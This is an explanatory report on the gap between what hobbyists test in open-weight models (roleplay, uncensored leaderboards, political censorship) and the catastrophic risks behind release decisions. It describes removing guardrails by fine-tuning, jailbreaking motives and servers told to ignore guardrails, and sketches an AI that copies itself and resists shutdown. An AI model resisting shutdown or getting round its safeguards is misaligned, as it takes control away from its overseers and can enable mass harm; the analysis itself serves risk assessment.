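# What Hobbyists Test in Open-Weight AI Models, and Whether It Bears on Catastrophic Risk

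## What is the mismatch, and why does it matter for releasing model weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of them, and anyone with a copy has the working model. Researchers and businesses use open-weight models heavily, and so do hobbyists, who run or modify them out of personal interest and not as paid evaluators or researchers.

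Hobbyists constantly test open-weight models and discuss the results in public. By reputation, they mostly test whether a model will write sexual content, swear, stay in character in a roleplay or talk freely about politics. Developers and governments that consider restricting releases worry about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm from AI that helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that acts outside human control. The mismatch is between what hobbyists test and what these developers and governments fear. It matters because a common argument for releasing weights is that all this outside testing is a reason to think a model is safe.

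### Why a release is final

Users of a closed model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface, and the model stays on computers that the company controls. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after launch: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or switch the system off. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded. Deleting the original files doesn't stop the copies from working, so a release cannot be recalled.

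Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study it, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history opaque. Outsiders may therefore be able to prompt an open-weight model and inspect its weights but not know what data it was trained on.

The stakes rise as models become more capable. In October 2026, the eight strongest models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were all closed, but *Media Monitor* puts open models only a few months behind.

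### Guardrails and uncensored models

Most developers train guardrails into a model before releasing it, so that it refuses requests they judge harmful. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to refuse little or nothing.

The alteration is not hard for people with the right skills. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried it on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that their employer, OpenAI, was about to release. They added a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, held up. They also noted that uncensored versions of many earlier open models were already publicly available.

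One of their results shows that a low score can reflect a model's refusal to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. On a set of written questions about planning biological attacks, the version meant for release scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the increase came from new biological training and some from the model no longer refusing.

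Hobbyists share such alterations and opinions about them in a few public places. r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware, named after LLaMA, a model that Meta released in 2023. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts model weights, including many modified versions that users upload. Roleplay forums are for people who write interactive fiction with a model playing one or more of the characters. Much of the activity in these places is ordinary use of the models, but some of it is probing, which means giving a model inputs to learn what it will or can do. When many outsiders probe a model without coordination and their findings become public, the result is called crowd scrutiny.

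### Three chains of steps

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what the AI model adds. That last part matters most, because people could attempt biological and computer attacks long before language models existed.

In biology, the usual chain of events starts with someone who has a basic technical education but no specialist experience and wants to recreate a known pathogen. They need materials, a laboratory, and the ability to carry out procedures that written instructions only partly capture. They also need to understand why failed attempts went wrong, and then they have to produce and release the agent. The model provides the advice they would otherwise need from an expert colleague. OpenAI, in a post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, counts physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an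 absolute one.

The cyberattack chain starts instead with advanced attackers, whom Wallace and colleagues expected to cause most of the catastrophic harm in this area. These attackers are limited by a shortage of skilled labour. In this chain, a group uses a model to find a flaw in widely used software, write code that exploits it and move through the victim's network. Because the model does work that would otherwise require skilled people, the group can attack many targets at once.

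Autonomous action needs no attacker. A system doing a long task has access to computers and perhaps money. It copies itself to machines its operator does not control, obtains the resources to keep running, resists shutdown, and does serious damage in the process. A person might have told it to do this, or it might do so unprompted.

### How a chain becomes a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a developer turns such a story into something it can test. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, evaluations can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, existing tools without frontier AI could not already cause it, and the damage would be either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.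 OpenAI sets two levels for each tracked capability. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while still developing it.

| Capability | High | Critical |
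|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
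| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | No threshold | No threshold |

The biology entry closely matches the chain. "Novice" identifies who acts, which is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Known threat" identifies the harm, and the comparison with 2021 identifies what the model adds. This addition is called uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's ability to do something compared with the other tools they have. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These are structured tests of whether a model can do something that a threat model depends on.

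Autonomous action fits the scheme least well. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as one category but split it up in 2025. It kept tracking self-improvement and moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, because it judged the threat model not yet mature enough. Even a leading developer had not settled what testers should look for in one of the three hazards, so it would be odd to expect more of hobbyists.

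The thresholds directly affect release decisions. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release. The team also considered marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. Compared with the open-weight models available at the time, gpt-oss may have added a little risk in biology.

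That baseline is different from the tools of 2021, and it changes over time. Even if each release adds little to the one before, a series of releases can add up to a large change from what the public had at the start.

Capabilities have also increased since 2025, when Wallace and colleagues placed existing frontier models solidly below High in cybersecurity. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High and could not rule out Critical for its then unreleased Astra model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

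### Which hazards the law names

Legislators have settled on nearly the same list. The European Union's AI Act is accompanied by a code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

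California's frontier AI law of September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) opens with a finding that mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires that a model materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical", and both take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws cover only models trained with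 more than 10^26 computing operations.

As worded, the cyberattack clause in California's law covers a model that attacks more or less alone. It seems to miss a skilled group closely steering a model, which is the case that worried Wallace and colleagues. The law also excludes information that people can already get, in similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. This marginal-risk test is stricter than comparing a new release with its rivals, because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that another model gives the same answer.

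None of these lists of risks includes sexual content, profanity or roleplay. The listed risk closest to hobbyists' reputed interest in politics is harmful manipulation, but producing partisan opinions is very different from manipulating a population.

### The argument and the objection

Defenders of open release often point out, as Zhang reports, that broad access lets more researchers audit a system and find its vulnerabilities together. Pushed as far as a verdict on safety, the reasoning runs like this:

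1. Open release invites many people to examine a model.
2. Many examiners find a model's serious flaws.
3. Examiners have reported few serious flaws in this model.
4. Therefore the model is probably safe.

The mismatch objection is directed at premise 2. Having many examiners helps only if some of them test for the relevant risks. Thousands of people can test-drive a car without any of them learning how it behaves in a crash.

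The argument also has a timing problem, whatever the examiners look at, because most crowd scrutiny of a model begins after its release and can inform only later release decisions. It resembles a well-known defence of open-source software, in which outsiders report bugs and maintainers publish fixes. But publishing a fix would not remove a dangerous capability from weights already released, because nobody can make the owners of existing copies install it.

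GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a partial exception. In August 2026 it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the American models it is compared with in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A smaller version had become popular under another name on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, before Z.ai published that version's weights. The public therefore got an early look at one model in the family, but Z.ai turned to specialists to evaluate security.

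People who raise the mismatch tend to treat three claims as one. Each claim requires different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

- **Attention:** hobbyists pay little attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action.
- **Competence:** hobbyists could not assess these hazards even if they tried.
- **Silence:** the absence of alarming reports from hobbyists is therefore uninformative.

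Counting what people post and test can settle the claim about hobbyists' attention. Whether they are competent to test for a hazard depends on their skills, equipment and access to test material, and may well differ by hazard. Wallace and colleagues drew many of their cybersecurity tasks from public hacking competitions, which a capable amateur could also attempt. For biology, they relied partly on unpublished data and outside specialists.

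The claim about silence does not follow from the other two. People sometimes find things they were not looking for, and someone who programs with a model every day may notice that it has become very good at breaking software. Even with plenty of attention and skill, silence would not be reassuring if people who found something dangerous kept it to themselves. The strength of silence as evidence depends on how much more likely a public report would be if the model were dangerous than if it were not, and that needs a separate argument.

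Even if the objection is entirely right, it only removes one reason for believing a model safe, without giving any reason to believe it dangerous. It also doesn't weaken positive findings. If a hobbyist shows that a model can do something alarming, it doesn't matter what hobbyists usually test. Professional testing is similarly limited. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. A lack of alarming reports from hobbyists should therefore be compared with a professional evaluation that found nothing, which also falls well short of proving a model safe.

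Of the three claims, attention is the easiest to check, because hobbyists do so much of their talking and testing in public.

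## What do hobbyists talk about and use open models for?

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) covers 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. Members wrote them between March 10, 2023, and January 30, 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. The totals exclude bots, one-word comments and deleted material.

Most of the discussion they describe is about getting models to work. Members ask whether a model will run on their computer, compare compressed versions of the same model, report bugs, and show each other the voice assistants, translators and search tools they have built. Safety of any kind is a minor subject, and so is what a model refuses to write, although that is supposedly a favourite topic.

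### What the forum study counted

The collection was too large to read in full, so Lee and colleagues used software to group posts with similar meanings into 56 topics. They kept 23 that were relevant to their research questions: what members mean by openness, why they adopt or avoid open models, and how they solve problems together. From these topics they took the posts with the most comments, excluding any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system problems or particular consumer hardware. This left 134 threads, which one researcher read and labelled by theme. The counts below come from the 55 threads about openness and adoption.

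| Theme | Times labelled | What members discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 314 | Regulation, convenience, what "open" should mean |
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools, experimenting, learning |
| Cost | 144 | Hardware and electricity against subscription fees |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping sensitive data at home |
| Business | 114 | Why companies give models away |
| Data | 66 | Licences and the use of people's writing for training |
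| Roleplay | 42 | Mostly defences of it, including erotic roleplay |
| Censorship | 34 | Mostly the view that models shouldn't be censored |
| Independence | 28 | Avoiding reliance on one company |
| Robustness | 28 | Models that don't change without notice |
| Performance | 23 | Open against closed models |
| Risk | 20 | How dangerous AI is |
| Local use | 18 | Working offline |
| Politics | 13 | The role of democracy in AI development |

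Tinkering came up almost four times as often as roleplay and censorship combined. Those two make up about 6% of the labels in the table, and risk makes up less than 2%. The threads were about choosing open models, so the counts reflect why members use the models, which may differ from what they test.

The politics row covers remarks about which governments are accountable to voters, not attempts to ask a model for its opinions, so it isn't evidence for or against the idea that hobbyists test models on political topics. The risk row also has little to do with catastrophic risk. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with one comment about companion apps that isolate people and harvest their data, and another about scams.

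Members did discuss laws meant to prevent catastrophes, but they opposed them. Regulation accounts for 85 of the open-source labels, more than four times as many as the whole risk theme. Members objected to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and some thought that "safety" was a pretext for large companies to keep out competitors. They also argued that there will always be bad actors, whatever models are available. This is an informal version of the marginal-risk argument, which people can make without testing a model.

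### What the forum study cannot rule out

The study's list of topics includes nothing about pathogens or hacking, but it covers too few of the posts to show that hobbyists ignore them. Its 22 named topics hold 10,651 posts, about a fifth of the collection. A catch-all holds another 23,123 posts, or 44%, that the software could not place. By subtraction, some 18,700 posts, more than a third, belong to topics that Lee and colleagues left out because they didn't bear on openness, adoption or shared problem-solving. The topics seem to be numbered from largest to smallest, and number 0, presumably the largest, is among those left out. Hardware is a reasonable guess for its subject. A few hundred posts about cyberattacks could easily be among the posts outside the named topics.

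Post counts may also understate how common roleplay is. Only one named topic clearly covers it, on models for writing stories, and that topic has 363 posts, or seven in every thousand. But roleplayers have their own forums, and r/LocalLLaMA attracts people interested in the technical side of models.

Forum members discussed one real security problem, malicious model files, in two of the 79 threads about development. The same number of threads announce uncensored models. Hobbyists share models in a file format called GGUF, and a file from a stranger can carry an attack on the program that opens it. One thread discusses a security advisory about the format, and the other discusses the dangers of malicious files. The danger comes from the software that loads the model, so the threads are relevant to the safety of hobbyists' own computers but hardly to whether a model could help someone attack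 a power company.

Members can also check claims about models carefully as a group when they want to know the answer. When one person measured how much quality a model lost through quantization, which compresses the weights to fit ordinary hardware, others added results for several levels of compression. Members accused people who posted impressive scores of picking favourable tasks, and reported models that did well on standard benchmarks but failed the members' own tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in 2023 that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of which was the forum's comment section. These examples support the premise that many examiners find a model's flaws, at least the flaws hobbyists run into themselves, such as worse performance than the developer advertised.

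The collection ends in January 2025, though, so it offers little evidence of how hobbyists have responded to the much more capable models released since. A member who tried a local model on a hacking exercise in 2023 would usually have had nothing to post about, because the model would have done poorly.

### What people send to open models

Records of how people use open models differ greatly from the forum discussions. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, sent through OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled about a third of this traffic by late 2025. Roleplay made up about 52% of their tokens and programming 15 to 20%, while translation, general questions and education had smaller shares. Chinese open models had more technical use, with about 33% of tokens for roleplay and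 39% for programming and technology.

"Roleplay" is a broad category here. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens concerned roleplaying games, 15.6% came under resources for writers, and 15.4% were adult content. If open models had the same mix, adult content would be about 8% of their tokens. The real share could well be higher, since people who want explicit material have a reason to choose models with looser filters. People also use closed models for roleplay. Closed models handled about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025 and 42% late in the year.

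Aubakirova and colleagues never saw the conversations; OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on roughly 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so a story that became explicit later could keep its original label. The labels go back only to May 2025, so they describe use in the middle and later part of that year.

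The categories are also too coarse to reveal hazardous requests. A request for help breaking into a network would probably count as programming, and a question about a pathogen as science or health. One small clue about biology is that machine learning and AI accounted for 80.4% of science tokens, leaving less than a fifth for all other sciences. But someone planning an attack, or even a cautious person testing whether a model would help with one, would have good reason to decline the discount and keep their prompts out of the sample.

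A more basic problem is that the study can't count models people run on their own computers, because that use doesn't pass through OpenRouter. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so use of small models may be growing even as their share of OpenRouter's traffic falls. OpenRouter's customers also include companies and developers. A roleplay app with thousands of users could generate a huge number of tokens through a single account, even if none of those users had heard of open weights.

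Token counts can also mislead, because they measure the amount of text, not the number of people or the importance of what they asked. Programming requests routinely contain more than 20,000 tokens because users send whole files of code. In a long roleplay, an app typically resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the same text is counted many times. Testing uses far fewer tokens. Someone who asked a model 500 questions, at 1,000 tokens for each question and answer, would use as many tokens as a programmer making 25 requests of 20,000 tokens, so even thorough probing for dangerous knowledge would add very little to the total.

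The 52% figure is good evidence that roleplay is a very large use of open models on a commercial service. It doesn't show that half of hobbyists roleplay, much less that half of their testing concerns sex.

### What leaks from private servers

Some private use becomes visible by accident. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama let people run models on their own hardware, and people sometimes leave the servers they set up open to the internet. Security companies scan for these servers.

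UpGuard (2025) found about 400 llama.cpp servers open at any one time in March 2025. Their owners were spread across many networks, which UpGuard took as a sign that they were hobbyists rather than companies. On 117 of the servers, anyone could read the most recent prompts. Of these, 50 showed the same stock test question about the uncertainty principle in physics, and 44 showed no prompt. A handful held standard analyses of software vulnerabilities, repeated requests for multiple-choice quizzes, or public documents, which UpGuard judged to be tests rather than regular use.

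Three servers, each running a different model, hosted long erotic roleplays. UpGuard recorded the prompts on two of them every minute for 24 hours and collected 952 distinct messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved fictional children. That is a serious harm, but not one of the catastrophic risks that release decisions depend on.

How common roleplay appears depends on whether servers or text are counted. Erotic roleplay was on fewer than 3% of the servers with readable prompts, where the most common sign of use was someone checking that the model worked, but roleplay accounted for far more text than everything else. OpenRouter's figures count text, which helps explain why roleplay is so much more prominent there than on the forum. The vulnerability analyses are a sign that people were trying models on security work in private, but a few boilerplate prompts are not evidence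 that anyone was looking for dangerous capabilities.

*Silent Brothers*, a much larger scan by SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys, examined machines rather than conversations. It identified 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than a hundred times produced nearly 76% of the observations. One classification placed 56% of the hosts on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Another placed 32% on telecom and residential networks, the same share as the biggest cloud companies. A large part of this activity may therefore come from homes, but the hosts are far from a sample of hobbyists alone.

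SentinelLABS found 201 hosts, or about one in 900, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its guardrails. That is a minimum, because the researchers could count only instructions that the servers revealed. An owner whose model had lost its guardrails through retraining would not need such an instruction. SentinelLABS also found that 48% of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. It considered the combination of tool calling, poor access controls and exposure to the internet the most severe risk it found, chiefly because outsiders could hijack the system. It did not find that the owners were testing what a model would do when acting alone.

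The project also didn't break down what people used the models for. The best description, though a vague one, is in the insurance trade publication *Carrier Management* (2026), which quoted SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade as saying the capacity was going to "all kinds of different stuff, some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". *Report: Open Source AI Creates Big Security Risks Beyond Tech Guardrails*, on the news site Techstrong.ai, reports that roughly 7.5% of visible deployments have configurations that could assist harm such as fraud and data theft. Such a configuration doesn't establish that anyone committed fraud, and fraud falls far short of mass harm.

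Some of the activity the scans pick up comes from outsiders. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%). Strangers had loaded or created models on them, so an uncensored model on such a server might belong to an intruder. The scans also miss hobbyists who install Ollama on a laptop and keep its default setting, which accepts connections only from that computer.

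### Why people push past refusals

Forum posts and server logs rarely reveal motives. Grosse and Ebert (2025) asked about motives directly in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, but they surveyed ordinary chatbot users, not hobbyists with open models. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 adults in the United Kingdom and surveyed the 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Nearly 93% of those surveyed used ChatGPT.

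Of the 906 respondents, 231 had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Grosse and Ebert call this jailbreaking, using the term in a deliberately broad sense that requires no technical trick. They variously give the proportion as a fourth, 28% and nearly a third. A fourth is the share of all 906, and 28% is the share of the 834 who answered the question about refusals. "Nearly a third" is somewhat high for either group. About two-thirds of the 351 people who said a chatbot had ever refused them had tried to get round it, so this seems to be a normal reaction to being refused.

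Grosse and Ebert report motives as percentages of all 906 regular users: 14.2% wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, 13.4% wanted entertainment, and 13.2% wanted specific information. Of the 231 who had actually tried, slightly more than half gave each motive, and 103 gave two or all three. The 129 who wanted to explore capabilities and boundaries come closest to probing in the sense used here. The 120 who wanted information may have wanted anything from medical advice to instructions for a crime. One respondent explained that they were writing a book and needed a gory scene.

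These percentages can't be applied directly to hobbyists, because the survey depends on people encountering refusals, and someone running an uncensored model encounters hardly any. The motives are more likely to apply than the percentages, especially since nearly the same motives had appeared in an earlier and very different group.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when attacking chatbots was a new pastime. They approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. The group included professional security testers, researchers, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked chatbots in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what the technology might do. Some wanted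 a job or attention on social media.

They often played games with an obvious winning condition, such as getting the model to give a recipe for methamphetamine, recommend cannibalism, or explain how to raise the dead. A player can tell that the model has complied without checking whether the recipe works. When participants talked about harms, they most often brought up misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. Inie and colleagues don't list biological weapons among the specific harms, but this means little because the interviewers hadn't asked for a list of harms.

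One participant thought racist output was unimportant in itself, but that it mattered a great deal whether a developer could stop a model from producing it. Someone who gets a model to swear may likewise be testing whether its developer can control it, and may have picked profanity because it is convenient and fairly harmless, so the subject of a request doesn't reliably show what the person is trying to find out.

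### Use, complaint and probing

Hobbyists' reputation for testing models mainly on sex and swearing conflates using models, complaining about them and probing them. Someone who spends an evening on an erotic story with a model is using it. If the model interrupts the story to lecture them and they grumble about it on a forum, they are complaining. They are probing when they vary the request to learn where the refusals start, or whether another version of the model refuses less.

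Most of the evidence for the reputation shows how people use the models. This is almost entirely true of OpenRouter's token counts and the roleplays that UpGuard found. The forum posts about censorship are mostly complaints. Members compared overcautious models to a dull knife and wanted to set their own standards, which shows what they dislike but not what they have systematically tried.

The boundaries between these activities aren't sharp. Inie and colleagues' participants moved constantly between playing with a model, using it for everyday tasks such as finding a recipe for sweet potato fries, and attacking it, and they thought all of it taught them something about the model's behaviour. A complaint such as "it refused to write my murder scene" is also a small finding about guardrails, but on its own it doesn't show how often the refusal happens, what exact words caused it, or whether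 the model could have done the task. Even the study's participants who attacked models on purpose mostly kept no organised record of what they had tried, only screenshots, scattered notes and memories.

That matters for crowd scrutiny, because a thousand people could use a model every day for a year and leave almost nothing that others could check or repeat. The exceptions are hobbyists who write down a fixed set of questions, run it on one model after another and publish the scores, as the makers of the community's leaderboards do.

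## What do the tests that hobbyists build measure?

Leaderboards and shared test suites are the clearest record of what hobbyists deliberately test. Most of these tests measure whether a model will answer, or how well it writes. A few also check whether the answers are correct. Correctness is closer to what a release decision depends on, because a model that agrees to help with an attack but gives wrong advice is of little use to the attacker.

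### The UGI Leaderboard

DontPlanToEnd, a pseudonymous Hugging Face user, runs the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much controversial information they know and are willing to share. About 1,810 users have liked the page, and in 2026 people were still asking for tests of newly uncensored models.

An earlier version had roughly 65 questions and tasks in five subjects that models often refuse to discuss:

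- activities that people generally frown upon
- the internet, from its professional to its deviant side
- statistics on uncomfortable topics
- offensive stories and jokes
- political and social controversies

The later version has categories for hazardous topics, entertainment and socio-politics. Hazardous topics could be anything from recreational drugs to pathogens, so that category may or may not bear on catastrophic risk. The author's policy has been to keep the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them, which also stops outsiders from checking what they cover. A high score in the hazardous category therefore doesn't establish that a model knows anything about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

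The earlier version gave each model three main scores. The UGI score averaged the five subjects and rewarded both answering and being right. A willingness score out of 10 measured, on a subset of the same questions, how far a user could push the model before it refused, departed from its instructions or added a moral disclaimer. An intelligence score, also out of 10, used the questions on which larger models tended to do better. The author acknowledged that willingness still affected the intelligence score, since nearly every question was one a model might refuse.

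The test conditions resembled hobbyists' own use. The author gave each model a short instruction to answer accurately regardless of morality or law, to find out whether the model could be uncensored if its user wished. A few models, including Claude 3 Opus, refused more often because of the instruction. The author also ran compressed versions of the models, as most hobbyists do. The compression probably made little difference to the results. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, one participant reported that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 64.6 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, at the leaderboard's level of compression and 65.2 with much lighter compression.

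The small number of questions was a bigger weakness. Another participant, AphidHf, noticed that every willingness score was a multiple of 10/11 and concluded that the score was based on 11 questions. A model that refused one question got 9.1, and a model that refused two got 8.2. AphidHf calculated that neither score was statistically distinguishable from a perfect 10. By the same method, a model that answers all 11 questions might answer only about 74% of similar ones, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

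AphidHf thought that a score of 7.3, which means three refusals, was reliably worse than a 10. Even that is doubtful, because if two models are equally willing and exactly one of them refuses on each of three questions, the same model will make all three refusals a quarter of the time by chance.

The author replied that the models ran on nearly deterministic settings and usually gave the same answers each time. This removes most of the random variation in the answers to each question, but the score still depends on which questions happen to be on the test. In the same discussion, a user complained that the leaderboard rated Tiger Gemma v2 less willing than UnslopNemo v2, when the user's own tests showed the reverse. With only 11 questions, either ranking could have been right.

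### Willingness and knowledge

The simplest measure of willingness is a refusal count, the number of prompts that a model declines. Researchers often automate the count by searching for stock phrases. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", and uses a separate classifier to measure whether a model can produce a harmful answer. Willingness and ability need separate measurements because a refusal count doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

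Suppose that four imaginary models each get the same 100 sensitive questions.

| Model | Refused | Answered | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Models A and B both have a refusal count of zero, although A is always right and B is always wrong. Someone who wants a storyteller that never lectures might be happy with either, but anyone assessing whether a model could help with an attack needs to see the last column.

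Counting correct answers out of 100 separates A from B but gives C and D the same score of 50. D's score reflects all it can answer correctly on this test, while C may be able to answer the 50 questions it refused. Because people can train refusals out of an open-weight model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, C could be much more capable than D.

The UGI score has this problem because it combines willingness with accuracy. AphidHf proposed sorting failures into refusals and wrong answers, then judging intelligence only on the questions a model answered. That would show that C was right every time it replied. But this method works badly for a model that refuses almost everything. AphidHf pointed out that three correct answers out of three shouldn't earn full marks if the model refused the other 62 questions.

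The leaderboard's author planned a different remedy, a separate set of general questions that no model would have a reason to refuse. Later data from the leaderboard includes a score for "natural intelligence". This score helps identify generally clever models, but a model that answers general questions well can still know little about the subjects it refuses to discuss.

Some hobbyists combine the two qualities on purpose. The *UGI Index*, one user's re-ranking of the leaderboard's data, adds up weighted scores for uncensored knowledge, natural intelligence and writing, then multiplies the total by willingness, so a model half as willing as an otherwise equal one gets half the score. This suits the Index's stated purpose of finding obedient models that fit on a home computer. It would be a misleading measure of danger, because a very knowledgeable model that refused everything would score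 zero. Another hobbyist imitates the UGI Leaderboard with 25 private questions marked by hand, and often gives a refusal no points for anything, including intelligence.

Low scores on professional tests can be just as ambiguous. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crime in the United States, examined why Gemma-2B, a small model, scored low for harmfulness. The model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the method used to get round its guardrails, and its low scores came mostly from these refusals. When it did comply, its answers could be as specific as those of larger models, though specific answers can still be wrong.

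*Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's analysis of terrorist misuse, describes a model's capability as the upper limit of the threat and its willingness as what determines how much of that capability a user can reach. Hobbyists mostly test willingness, so a measurement made on release day may not describe the altered version that people use a month later.

### Tests of roleplay and story writing

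Roleplayers have also built tests, which focus less on refusals than the community's reputation suggests. One hobbyist, a former quality-assurance engineer, put together 12 test prompts when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. Five of them check, among other things, whether a model will write explicit sex or extreme violence. The others test skills such as imitating a literary style, summarising a long chat and keeping track of what one character knows and another doesn't. The hobbyist ran each prompt four times with each group of settings and read all the results.

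The suite can detect reluctance that a refusal count would miss. Its author looked for "shyness", where a model continues the story but becomes vague when a scene gets difficult. Models showed this more often in violent scenes than in sexual ones. The author also checked for anatomical errors, so even the explicit prompts tested some knowledge.

On another forum, a member proposed a shared form for rating how well models write erotica and other fiction, with one to five stars each for language, pacing, bias, logic, creativity and sex scenes. The member warned that scores would depend on taste and the exact prompt and probably wouldn't be comparable. The first person to reply decided their favourite model didn't fit the form and wrote several paragraphs about it instead.

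*RP-Bench*, a 2026 project by a developer called LeviTheWeasel, is far more systematic. It covers 20 models and uses 2,013 votes from 338 people who compared pairs of responses. It also tracks faults that annoy roleplayers, such as deciding what the player's character does, changing tense or repeating text.

The results depended heavily on how much people read. Voters who saw single replies favoured Gemma 4 26B and models from Mistral and Google's Gemini family, although the leading models were statistically tied. In a smaller comparison of full 12-turn conversations, with 434 votes from 116 people, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 came first. AI judges were a poor substitute for the voters. Their rankings correlated slightly negatively with the votes on single replies. When LeviTheWeasel reversed the order of the two responses in 168 comparisons, the AI judge changed its answer in 64% of them.

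These tests are careful work on a question hobbyists care about, and *RP-Bench* acknowledges that its findings reflect its participants' taste. But a model could come first in all of these rankings without knowing how to grow a bacterium or exploit a software flaw.

### Tests of political censorship

Political tests, especially of Chinese models, have produced some of the community's most widely reported findings. In 2024 Leonard Lin, posting as leonardlin, tested Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in what he called a "weekend project". He ran it on his own machine to find questions that it reliably refused, and published about 95 of them with *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. He also wrote similar questions about other countries that the model would answer, which suggests that the subject of China caused the refusals.

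When Lin asked the same questions in Chinese, the model refused far fewer. Part of that difference may come from how he chose the questions. He selected ones that the model refused in English, which excluded any that it refused only in Chinese.

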